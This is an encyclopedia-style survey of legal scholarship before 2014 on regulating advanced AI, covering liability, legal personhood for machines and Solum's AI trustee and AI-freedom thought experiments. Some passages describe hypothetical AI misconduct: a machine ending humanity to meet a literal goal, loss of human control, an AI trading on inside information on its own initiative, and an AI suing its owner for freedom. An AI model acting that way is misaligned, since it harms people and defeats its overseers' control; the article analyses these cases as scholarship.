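# Legal scholarship on regulating advanced AI before 2014

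## What lawyers and AI-risk writers were each discussing before 2014

Legal scholarship on regulating advanced AI before 2014 is a small, mostly American body of work on what the law should do about machines that make their own decisions or might one day outthink people. It begins in 1981, when the best programs each gave expert advice on one narrow subject, and ends in 2013, when several US states already had laws on driverless cars. Its writers included law professors, practising lawyers and a federal judge. Their proposals ranged from legal personhood for machines to a public research programme for safe AI.

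Few legal scholars wrote about regulating advanced AI before 2014. The attorney Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, still described legal scholars' response to the prospect of AI regulation as "radio silence", although the literature on robots was somewhat larger.

During the same years, a separate group wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), called "strong AI" in older texts, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. The British mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, which would then design better ones still. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, posting online as lukeprog, compiled a timeline, ending in 1993, of early arguments that AI could be a catastrophic risk. Many of the later writers had links to the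 Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. *History of AI Risk Thought* traces the institute to the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky. The institute's main approach to the risk was to promote "Friendly AI", its term for advanced AI whose goals keep it from harming people. It thought a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce.

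An example that Scherer takes from the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, shows why goals matter so much. Suppose programmers give a very capable machine the goal of minimising human suffering. Because people find ways to suffer even in good conditions, the surest way to reach the goal is to end the human race. The machine has no malice and may understand perfectly well what its programmers meant, but it pursues the goal they wrote down.

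Scherer also distinguishes a loss of "local control", when the people legally responsible for a machine can no longer direct it, from a loss of "general control", when nobody can. Most of the lawyers wrote about accidents after which a victim could still sue a defendant in a working court. The AGI-risk writers worried about losing general control, after which a lawsuit may be of no use to anyone.

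### Three tools for a dangerous technology

A government can set rules before anyone gets hurt. It can ban an activity, require every new driver to pass a test before driving alone, or require a review board to approve a medical experiment before it starts. Scherer recommends that a legislature decide how much risk the public should bear and that a specialist agency work out the details. The agency may be slow, however. A US federal agency has to prepare an analysis, get approval from a White House office and take public comments, and by then the product may have caused harm or gone out of date.

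An agency also has to find the activity it regulates. AI research is harder to find than a nuclear power station because it needs little visible infrastructure. Its contributors can live in different countries, its components can come from people who never coordinated, and outsiders may be unable to tell how the finished system works. Before 2014 this looked like a very strong objection to regulation, because AI research seemed to need no more money than a college has. Scherer thought the objection was weaker by 2016. Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind in January 2014, and if large companies were going to lead the field, regulators would know where to find the research.

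Under liability law, a driver who hits a pedestrian while looking at a phone has to pay for the injury, and the prospect of paying gives other drivers a reason to watch the road. No official needs to foresee the accident. But a court can't act until somebody has been harmed and has sued, and the trial will then concentrate on the product feature that caused the harm. Scherer points out that the judge and jury may never hear about the technology's other dangers or its benefits.

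The third tool is public funding. Governments pay for medical research that companies would not fund themselves, and so influence which treatments exist without forbidding anything. A government could fund research on safe AI in the same way. Scherer doubts that this would be enough alone, because private spending on AI would far exceed public spending, and because a published safety method protects nobody unless something makes developers use it.

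How should a legislature choose between prior rules and liability? The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four considerations:

- **Knowledge.** If the people running an activity understand its dangers better than a regulator does, liability has the advantage of leaving the precautions to them.
- **Ability to pay.** A company that would go bankrupt long before it had paid for all the harm has too little reason to prevent it.
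- **Chance of a lawsuit.** The same is true of a company that expects to escape being sued, perhaps because nobody could trace the harm to it.
- **Running costs.** Courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct rules. By these standards, courts can handle a program that gives one customer bad financial advice, but the disasters that AGI-risk writers described call for direct rules, since no developer could pay for them. The choice was complicated because no one, including regulators, knew in 1990 or 2010 how to tell a safe AGI from a dangerous one.

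### Fault and cause

A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. In most cases the injured person sues for negligence, which means carelessness, and has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant fell short of it, that the injury is of a kind that courts recognise, and that the defendant's failure caused it.

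Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm even when nobody was careless. A college textbook chapter, also called *Introduction to Tort Law*, describes a fireworks display at which a rocket exploded near the crowd, setting fire to a spectator's clothes and injuring his eyes. The display company, Pyrodyne, blamed the manufacturer but had to pay anyway, because setting off rockets near a crowd is dangerous however carefully people do it. Sellers of defective products are also strictly liable, but the plaintiff must show that the defect existed at the time of sale. That condition is hard to apply to a machine that keeps learning after the sale, because it is unclear whether a machine that learns a harmful behavior in the customer's house was already defective in the shop.

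Causation has two parts. The first is cause in fact, which lawyers test by asking whether the victim would have been hurt "but for" what the defendant did. This test alone is far too broad, because under it a surgeon's parents would be a cause of any injury the surgeon inflicts. Courts therefore also require proximate cause, meaning a cause they consider close or foreseeable enough to carry legal responsibility.

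Proximate cause has no crisp definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Judges variously require the link between the wrong and the harm to be direct, foreseeable, or more than a coincidence, and these tests differ. In one English case, a man stabbed a woman who then refused treatment on religious grounds and died. The court held him responsible for her death, even though she might have lived if she had accepted treatment. If a second attacker had then deliberately killed her, the first would probably not have been held responsible for the death, because a later, free and highly culpable human act usually breaks the chain between the first wrong and the harm.

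For autonomous machines, most of the difficulty lies in proving proximate cause. Suppose a program does something its designer did not intend and could not have predicted. The designer's work is plainly a cause in fact, but whether it is a proximate cause is much less clear. The rule about later human acts gives little help, because a machine intervened, not a person. If the designer is excused and the user did nothing wrong either, the victim gets no compensation. Several early proposals are attempts to close this gap.

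### Companies and ships as legal persons

One way to close it would be to make the machine itself legally responsible. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Human beings qualify because they are human. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, contrasts them with "juridical" persons, which have the status only because a legal system grants it. The usual example is a company, which can own property, sign contracts, borrow money, sue, be sued and be guilty of a crime. Companies have fewer rights than human beings. Even in the United States, where they have more constitutional protection than elsewhere, they have no right against self-incrimination.

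Ships are an older and odder example. *The Sea Corporation* (Anderson 2023) shows that, over several centuries, maritime law gave merchant ships most of the features that people now associate with companies. A ship can be bound by a contract, commit a tort and be sued by name. It can be liable even when its owner is not, for instance if a charterer was in control at the time. The law also assumes that a ship has accepted the cargo documents once it has finished loading, so the ship can be liable for breaching a contract that its owner never made. Critics dislike that result, but Davies defends it in *In Defense of Unpopular Virtues*.

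It is unsettled how far the legal fiction that a ship is a person extends. Anderson writes that US courts have never let a ship sue in its own name, only in its owner's. Justice William O. Douglas took the opposite view in his 1972 dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sierra Club v. Morton*, citing a collision case in which a ship could counterclaim in its own name. The lawsuit was about a California valley where Disney planned a ski resort. The majority held that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, could not bring the case because it had not claimed any injury to itself or its members. Douglas wanted the valley to be the plaintiff. He reasoned that if ships and companies could be parties to lawsuits, a valley could be too, represented by the people who knew it.

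Juridical persons do not think, so a mind has never been a condition of legal personhood. That removes one objection to making a machine a legal person, and Chesterman accepts that most legal systems could do it, but whether they should is a separate question. Most juridical persons are groups of human beings, though exceptions include temples in India and a river in New Zealand. A machine with duties but no property could not pay damages, while one with property might serve mainly to protect its makers, who could shift the risk to it and keep their own money out of claimants' reach.

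Chesterman also finds that this debate mixes two arguments. Some writers want personhood for machines because it would be useful, as it is for companies. Others suggest, often implicitly, that a machine sufficiently like a human would deserve it. The examples of ships and companies support only the first argument.

### What computers could do at the time

How speculative a proposal was depends on what AI could do when it was written. In 1981 the most impressive commercial programs were expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed. Programs that held conversations mostly relied on tricks. Chesterman recalls Eliza, a 1960s program that turned users' phrases back into questions, and some users insisted that it had understood them even after hearing how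 it worked.

By 1992 expert systems had spread through business and disappointed many buyers. A program at IBM had learned backgammon by playing against itself and was approaching the level of the best human players. Computers traded stocks by fixed rules. People could therefore imagine a machine that managed investments, but one that could plausibly demand its freedom existed only in fiction.

A 1996 essay about agents making decisions across a network extrapolated from existing technology. By then the web was open to the public, and simple software agents were using it to sort mail or find the cheapest copy of a music CD. In February of that year, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match.

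By 2012 robot law had become much less speculative. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* the year before, the US military was flying armed drones by remote control, and Google was testing driverless cars on public roads. The "flash crash" of 2010 had shown how quickly trading algorithms could move a market. AGI still looked remote. According to figures that Scherer collects, a typical laptop in 2012 did about 50 billion calculations a second, while an estimate for the human brain was about 20 million times higher. In autumn 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which set off the boom in the methods behind today's AI. Almost none of the legal literature before 2014 took that result into account.

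### Law reviews

Many of the legal proposals appeared in US law reviews, which are scholarly journals published by law schools. According to Times Higher Education's *US law reviews’ dirty game* (2015), law students judge the submissions to almost all the general reviews and more than half of the specialised ones, and these students get the job largely on their first-year results. In most other fields, experts in the subject decide what a journal prints.

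Lawyers have long complained about this. In a 2004 article excerpted in *The Special Case of Law Reviews*, the federal judge Richard Posner called the editors "inexperienced both in law and in editing." Critics also commonly complain that the journals print strange theoretical pieces with no bearing on legal practice. An essay in Inside Higher Ed replies that the critics overgeneralise, and that law reviews exist primarily for the students who work on them.

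Student-edited law reviews probably made it easier to publish an article about the rights of a machine that did not exist. Editors could accept it because it was new and well argued, without a computer scientist's approval. Its publication is therefore very weak evidence that its technical assumptions were sound.

### The cases in order of date

- **1981 to 1992:** Early writers try to fit intelligent machines into existing legal categories.
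- **1992:** Lawrence Solum asks whether an AI could be a trustee or hold constitutional rights, in an article that Chesterman calls seminal.
- **1996:** Curtis Karnow proposes certifying AI agents and compensating their victims without proof of fault.
- **2001 to 2013:** AGI-risk writers comment on law and regulation, usually in passing.
- **2004:** Richard Posner treats superintelligent machines as one catastrophic risk among many.
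- **2010:** John McGinnis argues for funding friendly AI instead of regulating AI.
- **2010 and 2011:** Gabriel Hallevy writes on the criminal guilt of robots, F. Patrick Hubbard on personhood, and Samir Chopra and Laurence White on machines as legal agents.
- **2011 and 2012:** Robot-law scholars take up liability, open platforms and the handing of decisions to machines.
- **2012:** The first We Robot conference meets in Miami.

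## Fitting intelligent machines into existing legal categories, 1981 to 1992

Lawyers usually approach something new by asking which familiar thing it most resembles. The political scientist Lehman-Wilzig (1981), in *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, compared robots to six familiar things, from a defective product to a hired agent. The article grew out of a paper he gave at a 1979 symposium. According to Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, the first half is mostly about the threat that powerful AI might pose to humanity, and the second half is about how the law could classify such machines.

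Lehman-Wilzig was mostly choosing categories for machines that did not exist yet. In 1988 McNally and Inayatullah, two planners at the Hawaii Judiciary, quoted his article at length in *The Rights of Robots*, including a list of things that machines had done or that theorists had shown to be possible. The list included learning from mistakes, reproduction, endless self-repair and curiosity. The source for curiosity was a 1953 book by W. Grey Walter, whose machines were small wheeled devices that steered towards a light.

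### A robot in six categories

A hypothetical accident shows how much depends on the comparison. A florist buys a delivery robot that works out its own routes. Months later, it starts cutting across a cycle path, where it knocks down a cyclist and breaks her wrist. The robot had no defects when it left the factory, and the florist has followed the manual. Who pays the hospital bill?

If the law treats the robot as a product, the cyclist can sue the manufacturer. On Lehman-Wilzig's account, she might also have a claim against the importer, the wholesaler, the shop, and anyone who repaired, installed, inspected or certified the robot. This category suited the accidents that had already happened. In Michigan, a robot's arm had pinned a machinist against a safety pole and killed him, which McNally and Inayatullah describe as an industrial accident. The category is a worse fit for a robot that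 changes after the sale. McNally and Inayatullah expected manufacturers to argue that the robot had reprogrammed itself, or that the buyer had reprogrammed it. The florist's robot learned its shortcut on the job, so its manufacturer could raise that defence.

If the law treats the robot like a dangerous animal, its keeper may have to pay for the harm it causes. In *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*, the law professor Wein (1992) quotes the AI researcher Yorick Wilks on how English common law separates tigers from dogs. A tiger's keeper is liable for any harm it does, but a dog's owner gets more leeway because one bite does not prove that a dog is savage. The florist would therefore have to pay if robots are treated like tigers, or if they are treated like dogs and he already knew about the shortcut.

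Lehman-Wilzig thought the move from product to animal changed little about who pays but was still "the most critical step". He argued that a court comparing a robot to an animal would be attributing consciousness to it, and that the higher categories would then inevitably follow. English legal history counts against this. For centuries the Crown could confiscate an object that had caused a death, known as a deodand, and Wein notes that it took a railway locomotive as late as 1842. The law did not go on to treat locomotives as servants or children. In a later lecture, Lehman-Wilzig (2007) moved the decisive line to a later step, between consciousness, which ancient law ascribed to animals, and volition, the ability to choose what to do.

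The third comparison is with a slave, and the outcome depends on which slave law a court borrows. According to Lehman-Wilzig, Jewish law did not make masters pay for injuries their slaves caused, because slaves could understand the consequences of their acts. Roman law took the same view of crimes but held masters liable in civil cases. Wein adds that in early Rome the master had to hand the slave over to the injured person, and only later could he pay money instead. The cyclist might therefore get her hospital bill paid, be given the delivery robot, or receive nothing. Heine and Quintavalla, two legal scholars in Rotterdam, find that where slaves ran businesses for their owners, Roman law had several coexisting remedies, meant to balance the owners' interests against those of the people who dealt with the slaves.

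McNally and Inayatullah thought courts would most likely compare robots to slaves, given who holds power in the world. The comparison fails for punishment, because a robot has no money and it is hard to see what punishing it would mean. They considered giving the robot to the victim to use, reprogramming it, or destroying it.

The next category is the adult of diminished capacity, who is legally independent but less able than others to control their actions or understand the consequences. A robot in this category would also be independent, so the cyclist would presumably have to sue the robot itself, which owns nothing. McNally and Inayatullah also objected to the category, because they expected robots to be the most intelligent species and thought the doubt would be about their morality.

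They found it more useful to compare the robot to a "whiz kid" who has plenty of brain power and little wisdom. Lehman-Wilzig (2007) likewise separates children from other people of diminished capacity, because a child can be intelligent and still make bad decisions. At common law, parents are not automatically liable for harm their children do, but they may be liable for careless supervision. Under this comparison, the florist would be liable only if he should have watched the robot more closely. It is unclear, however, when a robot would come of age.

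The last category is the agent, someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. Lehman-Wilzig called it "tailor-made" for a humanoid robot. An agent needs no legal capacity, so a slave, an infant or an insane person can be one, and it need not formally accept the job. As the principal, a florist who sends a robot to deliver flowers would be liable for harm it causes while delivering them.

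Even this fit is imperfect, because agents differ in how much freedom they have. In his later lecture, Lehman-Wilzig contrasts a butler, who dresses his employer as the employer wishes, with an airline pilot, whose passengers choose the city and leave the flying to the pilot. The robot is more like the pilot, because the florist chose the addresses and left the route to the robot. The florist could then argue that the robot was an independent contractor, and as Wein explains, someone who hires a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. The cyclist would again have a claim only against the robot, which has no money.

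On the same facts, then, the manufacturer, the florist or nobody may have to pay, depending on what the court compares the robot to. The robot's abilities do not settle which comparison is right, and a court would probably choose the one that placed liability where it already thought it belonged.

### How robots might win rights

McNally and Inayatullah were more interested in whether robots would have rights of their own. Colleagues had ridiculed the question, but the two wrote their paper to persuade readers that there was a strong possibility of robots having rights within 25 to 50 years (between 2013 and 2038).

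They took their definition of legal rights from Christopher Stone, a law professor whose 1972 article on legal rights for trees was cited in Justice Douglas's *Sierra Club* dissent. Stone held that a thing has legal rights if it can start a lawsuit, if the court takes injury to it into account, and if it benefits from the remedy. An owner who sues someone for beating his slave and keeps the damages is exercising his own right, and the slave has a right only if he can sue for his own pain and recover the damages himself.

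McNally and Inayatullah gave a political account of how robots might gain rights. They argued that in the West, the idea of individual rights grew up with market capitalism, which needed stable and predictable law. In their account, capitalism also depended on exploiting women, workers, colonies and nature, which was easier if they counted as less than the people in charge. Groups without rights had to win them in ideological and sometimes militant battles. McNally and Inayatullah predicted that robots would gain rights only if this strengthened the capitalist system, most likely in a crisis when anarchy and unpredictable law threatened it. They thought AI might help to cause that crisis.

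They also described an economic argument for robot rights. According to a magazine article they quote, employers in Sweden paid the same taxes for robots as for human workers, and some Japanese companies paid union dues for them. A supporter could say that the robots were paying these sums out of their own labour and should get something in return.

McNally and Inayatullah used a model by the political scientist Neal Milner, who had drawn on research into the rights of children, women and disabled people. In Milner's model, people first come to see a group as rational, and an ideology then develops to justify treating it differently. Authority begins to shift within the institutions that control the group. Supporters form networks that connect potential clients with lawyers, and legal representation becomes available and then routine. Finally, the government represents the group. McNally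 and Inayatullah expected the first stage to be the hardest for robots, because in Western thought only independent adults count as rational.

The model may not transfer well. The groups it is based on were all human, so their supporters did not have to show that anyone would benefit. The paper also conflates two arguments that Chesterman later separated, that personhood is useful and that a machine might deserve it. Its prediction is entirely about usefulness to an economic system, but the paper also draws on American Indian and Buddhist thought and on the Indian philosopher P. R. Sarkar to argue that robots, like animals and plants, should have rights because of what they are. If that argument is correct, robots deserve rights whether or not this is useful to capitalism, and they do not have to be rational first.

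Some of the technical forecasts were poor. For instance, the authors reported that computers built from living material were due in the early 1990s. The political prediction is harder to test because the authors predicted a crisis without saying what would count as one.

### Mr Stagg and the cash machine

Wein, who taught at Brooklyn Law School and published in the same year as Solum, began with a case about a familiar device, the cash machine. On 4 January a Mr Stagg deposited $608 in one and did not notice that the slip was dated 4 March. In early April the bank told him that his account was overdrawn. He explained the mistake and demanded his money, but a week later the bank filed a felony theft complaint against him, and he spent two days in jail. The incorrect slip came to light in May. Stagg refused to give up his right to sue over the arrest, and the case settled for $50,000, of which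 the bank's president contributed $19,000 and its vice-president $1,000.

A human teller could have said when the money came in. Wein explains what had changed through the history of liability for workers. A Roman master answered for a slave as he would for any other property. After slavery ended, employers still had to pay for the harm their workers did, but now because they could afford to, and the worker was a person who could also be at fault. If a driver hits a pedestrian with the company truck, the employer and the driver are both liable and the truck is not. If a machine replaces the driver, the result is what Wein called "slavery flourishing anew, without moral qualm", because there is again only an owner and a piece of property.

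Stagg's case supports only part of this account. Two bank officers did pay, presumably for having a customer arrested. That was a human decision, as was everything else in the affair except the wrong date.

Wein's main evidence was a series of cases in which using a machine changed its owner's legal responsibilities, sometimes by reducing them. At an airport car park in New York, a ticket machine at the entrance would apparently give a ticket to anyone, including people on foot. A thief took one, paid at the exit and drove away in a Ms Ellish's car. The court held in 1973 that customers of an automated car park bear the risk of such thefts, although courts often held operators of staffed car parks responsible for stolen cars.

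In a 1972 insurance case, by contrast, the court held a company to a notice its computer had sent out. A driver had let his policy lapse and then killed a pedestrian. He sent in the overdue premium and asked for backdated cover, and a human agent told the company about the death. The computer, which nobody had programmed to handle such a request, sent out a notice reinstating the policy.

Wein concluded from such differences that some machines were becoming "legal agents", with duties but not rights. This does not follow, because both cases concerned what a company owed, and neither the ticket machine nor the computer was sued. Wein also cited a ruling that a coin-operated gas meter made sales by itself, but that ruling had already been overturned on appeal.

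Wein foresaw the objection that almost anything can affect who is liable. He replied with the philosopher John Dewey's view that a legal person is whatever bears rights and duties. But in the passage Wein quotes, Dewey excludes molecules and trees because they would behave the same with or without duties. The same is true of a ticket machine, but its owner can respond to a duty by buying a better one. Most car parks later switched to machines that give out a ticket only when a car drives in, which supports putting the duty on the owner.

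### Machines more capable than people

All four authors considered machines that outdo people, but only Lehman-Wilzig and the two planners imagined machines that might do so in general. Lehman-Wilzig cited a psychologist's suggestion that by the 21st century people would be debating whether robots should vote. He remarked in a footnote, which Harris quotes, that from there it would be "but a small step to AI leadership". He proposed building future law out of the existing categories, with robots gaining a more human status as their powers grew. In his later lecture, Lehman-Wilzig (2007) advised lawmakers to let society get used to such beings first, since laws imposed "from on high" would probably cause a backlash. That advice is sensible if the machines improve slowly, but it would be of little help with the self-improving machine that Good described in 1965.

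McNally and Inayatullah wanted judges and legislators to plan for robot rights before a crisis. They also suggested that the law might require robots to carry a built-in rule like the novelist Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, and to shut themselves down if their rules conflicted. They saw problems with this, since a robot might have to choose between one person and many, or might hurt somebody by shutting down.

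Wein cited measurements only for single tasks. In one study, a neural network identified 97.2% of the heart attacks among emergency-room patients, compared with 77.7% for physicians, and raised fewer false alarms. Some judges had already begun to prefer a machine's judgment. In *The Legal Rights of Robots*, the lawyer Freitas (1985) describes a 1981 case in which a US court inferred that a pilot had been negligent, partly because he switched off the autopilot in a crisis.

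A machine that does better than doctors overall will still fail some patients whom a doctor would have saved. Wein accepted that a hospital would usually not be negligent for using such a machine, which leaves those patients with nobody to sue. He therefore wanted courts to allow lawsuits against the machine itself. He drew on the philosopher John Snapper's proposal for a "mechanical medic" that would be liable without proof of fault and would have to carry its own insurance. Snapper answered the objection that a machine cannot pay by saying that hospital doctors seldom pay either, because their insurers pay for them.

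Snapper's scheme would compensate the cyclist without anyone having to decide whether the robot was more like a dog or a child. But a law requiring the florist to insure the robot would do the same, and the robot would not have to be responsible for anything.

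## Could an AI be a trustee or hold constitutional rights? Solum, 1992

Wein wanted the law to allow suits against machines so that victims would be compensated. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum, then a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, used imaginary lawsuits to try to advance a philosophical debate about whether machines could think. He accepted that no existing program raised a serious question for a court.

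Two thought experiments dominated that debate. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human. The machine passes if it fools questioners about half the time. The philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 with the "Chinese Room". A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in. People outside believe someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man is only matching shapes. Searle concluded that a program also works only on the shapes of symbols, so good answers do not show that it understands anything.

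Solum complained that nothing practical depended on either experiment. A judge has to appoint the trustee or refuse, and Solum suspected that only some of the philosophers' claims would affect the decision. He also argued, more tentatively, that the law is a store of practical judgments, so an answer about machines should fit what courts already accept in other cases. He warned in a footnote that a legal conclusion does not settle the moral question, because the law is often morally wrong.

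Solum used the trustee case to ask whether a machine could be competent enough to do a responsible job, and the constitutional rights case to ask whether it could have the kind of mind that deserves protection. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, write that the law creates companies but merely recognises human beings. A machine trustee could be a legal creation, like a company, but a machine that demanded its freedom would be claiming that the law had failed to recognise an existing person.

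### An AI as trustee

A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. A father might leave shares to a trustee who manages them, pays the income to his widow for life and then passes the shares to his children.

Solum imagined computers taking over a trustee's work in three stages. At first, a program places the investments, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human trustee checks its work and makes the final investment decisions. Later, programs become better investors than people, and those who set up trusts begin to insist that the trustee follow the program's advice, perhaps because trusts do worse when the human overrides it. One human can now look after thousands of trusts, and does little except sign documents and deal with the occasional lawsuit. Finally, someone setting up a trust names the program as trustee, because a human would charge a fee and might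 steal the money.

US trust law already let companies and governments serve as trustees, so a trustee did not have to be a human being. But people make the decisions for companies and governments. Solum therefore asked whether the program could do the job, and considered two reasons to doubt it.

One objection to an AI trustee was that it could not be held responsible. A trustee who invests carelessly may have to make up the loss, and an AI has no money of its own. Solum answered that it could buy insurance, possibly for less than a human trustee would pay. But insurance might not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and a court can't jail a program for theft. Solum thought how much this mattered depended on the purpose of punishment. If the purpose is to deter theft, a program that can't steal does not need deterring, and is a better trustee for that reason. If the purpose is to give offenders what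 they deserve, or to teach the public a lesson, it is hard to see what punishing a program would achieve. Solum did not resolve this problem, but he pointed out that the law convicts companies of crimes even though it is far from certain that a company can deserve punishment.

The other doubt was about judgment. Solum took an example from a standard summary of trust law, in which a trust directs its trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government. After the revolution the bonds are worthless, and a court would tell the trustee to stop buying them. Solum imagined a program that kept buying and treated the low prices as a bargain. The trust could provide for a human to take over in an emergency, but the program would still have to recognise the emergency. To cope with every surprise, it would need a general ability to work out which facts matter in a new situation, and AI researchers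 had failed to give programs that ability.

A trustee also has to be fair. If the widow suddenly needs more income, paying her more may leave less for the children. If somebody sues the trust, the trustee has to decide whether to settle and whether the lawyers are wasting the trust's money. Solum added that human trustees often make these decisions badly.

Solum concluded that AIs would not qualify as trustees, even for simple trusts, until at least some of them could respond to surprises, judge fairly and instruct lawyers. As far as he could find, the law had no separate category of trustee for simple trusts, so anyone who could legally manage a simple trust could also manage the most complicated one. He was open to creating a new category of AI trustee for simple trusts, provided that an unexpected lawsuit would not leave the trust with nobody in charge.

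Solum had an answer for critics who might say that the human waiting in reserve would be the real trustee. He compared the AI to a friend who agrees to manage a trust for somebody's children and to hand it over to a replacement if there is a lawsuit. If nobody ever sues, it would be odd to say that some unidentified lawyer had been the trustee all along.

Solum's answers to the two doubts do not fit together well. He set deterrence aside because the program could not steal. But in a footnote he accepted that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, such as trading on inside information from other AIs. A program with enough judgment to deal with the Russian revolution is more likely to be capable of this than one that only follows instructions. So the more judgment an AI has, the less Solum can rely on its being unable to do wrong.

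Moussa and Windle (2016), in *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, reran both of Solum's thought experiments as law students at Georgetown. They proposed correcting an AI that misbehaves instead of punishing it. Its supervisors could modify it, cut it off from the network or delete it without a backup. This is a sensible substitute for prison only if the supervisors discover the wrongdoing and still control the program. They were more optimistic than Solum about an AI's judgment, because a program might learn moral principles from large numbers of examples. They agreed with him that a trustee would need a nearly complete set of human intellectual abilities.

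It is also unclear why the AI, rather than its owner, should be the trustee. Solum assumed that a company would own the software. That company could be the trustee, let the program do the work and pay for the program's mistakes. The beneficiaries might still get most of the savings, and the law would not need a new kind of legal person. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, takes a similar view of AI in general. He would require the people behind an AI to provide financial security for the harm it might do.

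### An AI sues for its freedom

Solum's second case is set further in the future, when AIs drive cars, run factories, serve as trustees and write best-selling romance novels. One of them finds a lawyer and sues its owner under the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which abolished slavery.

Some rights for AIs would be easy to justify because they would benefit people. If freedom of speech exists to produce useful information, and AIs produce it, people gain by letting AIs speak. Solum set aside such reasons and asked whether a court should free the AI for its own sake. He considered three arguments the owner could make against freeing it.

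The owner could first argue that the AI is not human. Companies are not human either, and they have constitutional rights to free speech and to compensation if the government takes their property. But Solum refused to rely on this comparison, because a company's rights may only represent those of its shareholders. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, presents the company as one of Solum's potential justifications for giving AIs legal standing. That is accurate for the trustee case, where he did draw on companies, but in the constitutional case he said that they gave the AI's claim no positive support.

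Solum had a better reply to the claim that "person" simply means "human". People use the words interchangeably because every person they have met has been human, and a society that dealt with intelligent machines every day might come to distinguish them. He had no argument against the view that morality covers only human beings. That view reminded him of slave owners who denied rights to slaves because they were not white, but he admitted that this was an intuition and would not persuade anyone who held the view.

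Moussa and Windle offered the owner a different argument, that an AI's claim to rights might weaken as it became more intelligent. They reasoned that human rights exist to serve human ends, and that an AI that improved itself beyond human understanding might have goals unlike any human being's. This shows at most that such an AI might need different rights, since a being with strange goals can still have an interest in pursuing them.

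The owner could also argue that people own what they make. Solum traced this argument to the philosopher John Locke, who held that a person owns the product of his labour. But the argument would also let parents own their children. Locke answered that God gives children life, but Solum thought most people would reject the ownership of children even if they believed that parents literally made them. The fact that an AI is artificial does not help the owner either. If scientists built an exact copy of a human being from raw chemicals, the copy would not be their slave. Whether an AI can be property therefore depends on whether it is a person, which the court has to decide anyway. Solum added that even if AIs began as property, their owners could free them, and the law could give them some rights in the meantime.

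### What a machine might lack

The owner's remaining argument is that the AI lacks some quality that every person has. The AI may behave as if it had this quality, but a simulated mind may be no more real than a simulated earthquake. Solum considered six candidates for the missing quality.

He argued that courts should not consider two of them, souls and interests. A judge in a country with many religions should not decide a case on a disputed theological premise. Nor should a judge rely on the claim that an AI could have no interests because it cannot live a good life, since citizens disagree deeply about what a good life is. These replies show only that a court should not rule against an AI on those grounds, not that an AI has a soul or interests. Readers who do not share Solum's view of how courts should reason need not accept them.

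Solum answered the objection that an AI would lack free will by pointing out that human decisions have physical causes too. He thought the most plausible account was that an action is free if it results from conscious reasoning and deliberation, and an AI's action could meet that condition. He imagined a device with a red button marked "Obey" that overrode an AI's will. An AI under its control would lack freedom, but so would a human with a similar device in the brain, and nobody would conclude from this that humans in general are not free.

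The other three qualities are consciousness, feelings and intentionality, which means that a thought or a word is about something. Solum thought consciousness mattered because a being that cannot experience its own life as good or bad has no ends of its own for rights to protect. In his imaginary trial, the AI testifies that it is conscious. The owner's lawyer says it is a zombie, a being that acts as if it were aware but isn't. The AI's lawyer replies that the jurors can't observe their neighbours' consciousness directly either, and infer it from what their neighbours say and do.

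Solum thought a court should start by presuming that a computer was not conscious, because so far as anyone knew, only brains had ever produced consciousness. Behaviour that only conscious beings had shown before would count against this presumption. He expected the jurors' daily lives to matter a great deal. If they were used to saying that the car "knows all the good shortcuts", they would probably have little patience with the Chinese Room argument. He reasoned similarly about feelings. Emotions might depend on hormones, in which case a computer could not have them, but nobody had shown this.

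The prediction about jurors is weak evidence that an AI has beliefs. Jurors might get used to talking about its beliefs for convenience even if it had none. Solum saw this problem and conceded that behaviour alone could not prove that an AI was conscious, because somebody might build one that reproduced only the outward signs. If scientists came to understand how brains produce consciousness, they might find nothing similar inside the AI, and he thought this would probably be decisive. If they found relatively similar processes, he thought there would be very good reason to treat it as a person. His objection to Searle was that nobody knew enough to rule out finding such processes.

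Solum's answer on whether an AI should be a legal person depends on long experience of very capable AIs and a well-confirmed theory of the human mind, neither of which existed in 1992. He thought nobody could settle the question until people had a pressing reason to decide it. He considered the Chinese Room irrelevant to whether an AI could be a trustee, because a beneficiary needs the trustee to invest well and pay on time, and an AI could do both without understanding the trust document.

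Moussa and Windle kept this division. They thought computers in 2016 were much closer to being competent to take on duties than to having a proper claim to rights. But in their conclusion they credited Solum with arguing that AIs should not have constitutional rights. Solum set out the objections to such rights in order to answer them, and he left the question open.

### The Turing test as a legal standard

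According to Chesterman, the habit of bringing the Turing test into discussions of legal personhood began with Solum's article. In his 2026 chapter, he criticises the idea that a machine should become a legal person once nobody can tell it from a human being. He argues that the test measures whether a machine can deceive people in conversation, while legal responsibility depends on agency and intent.

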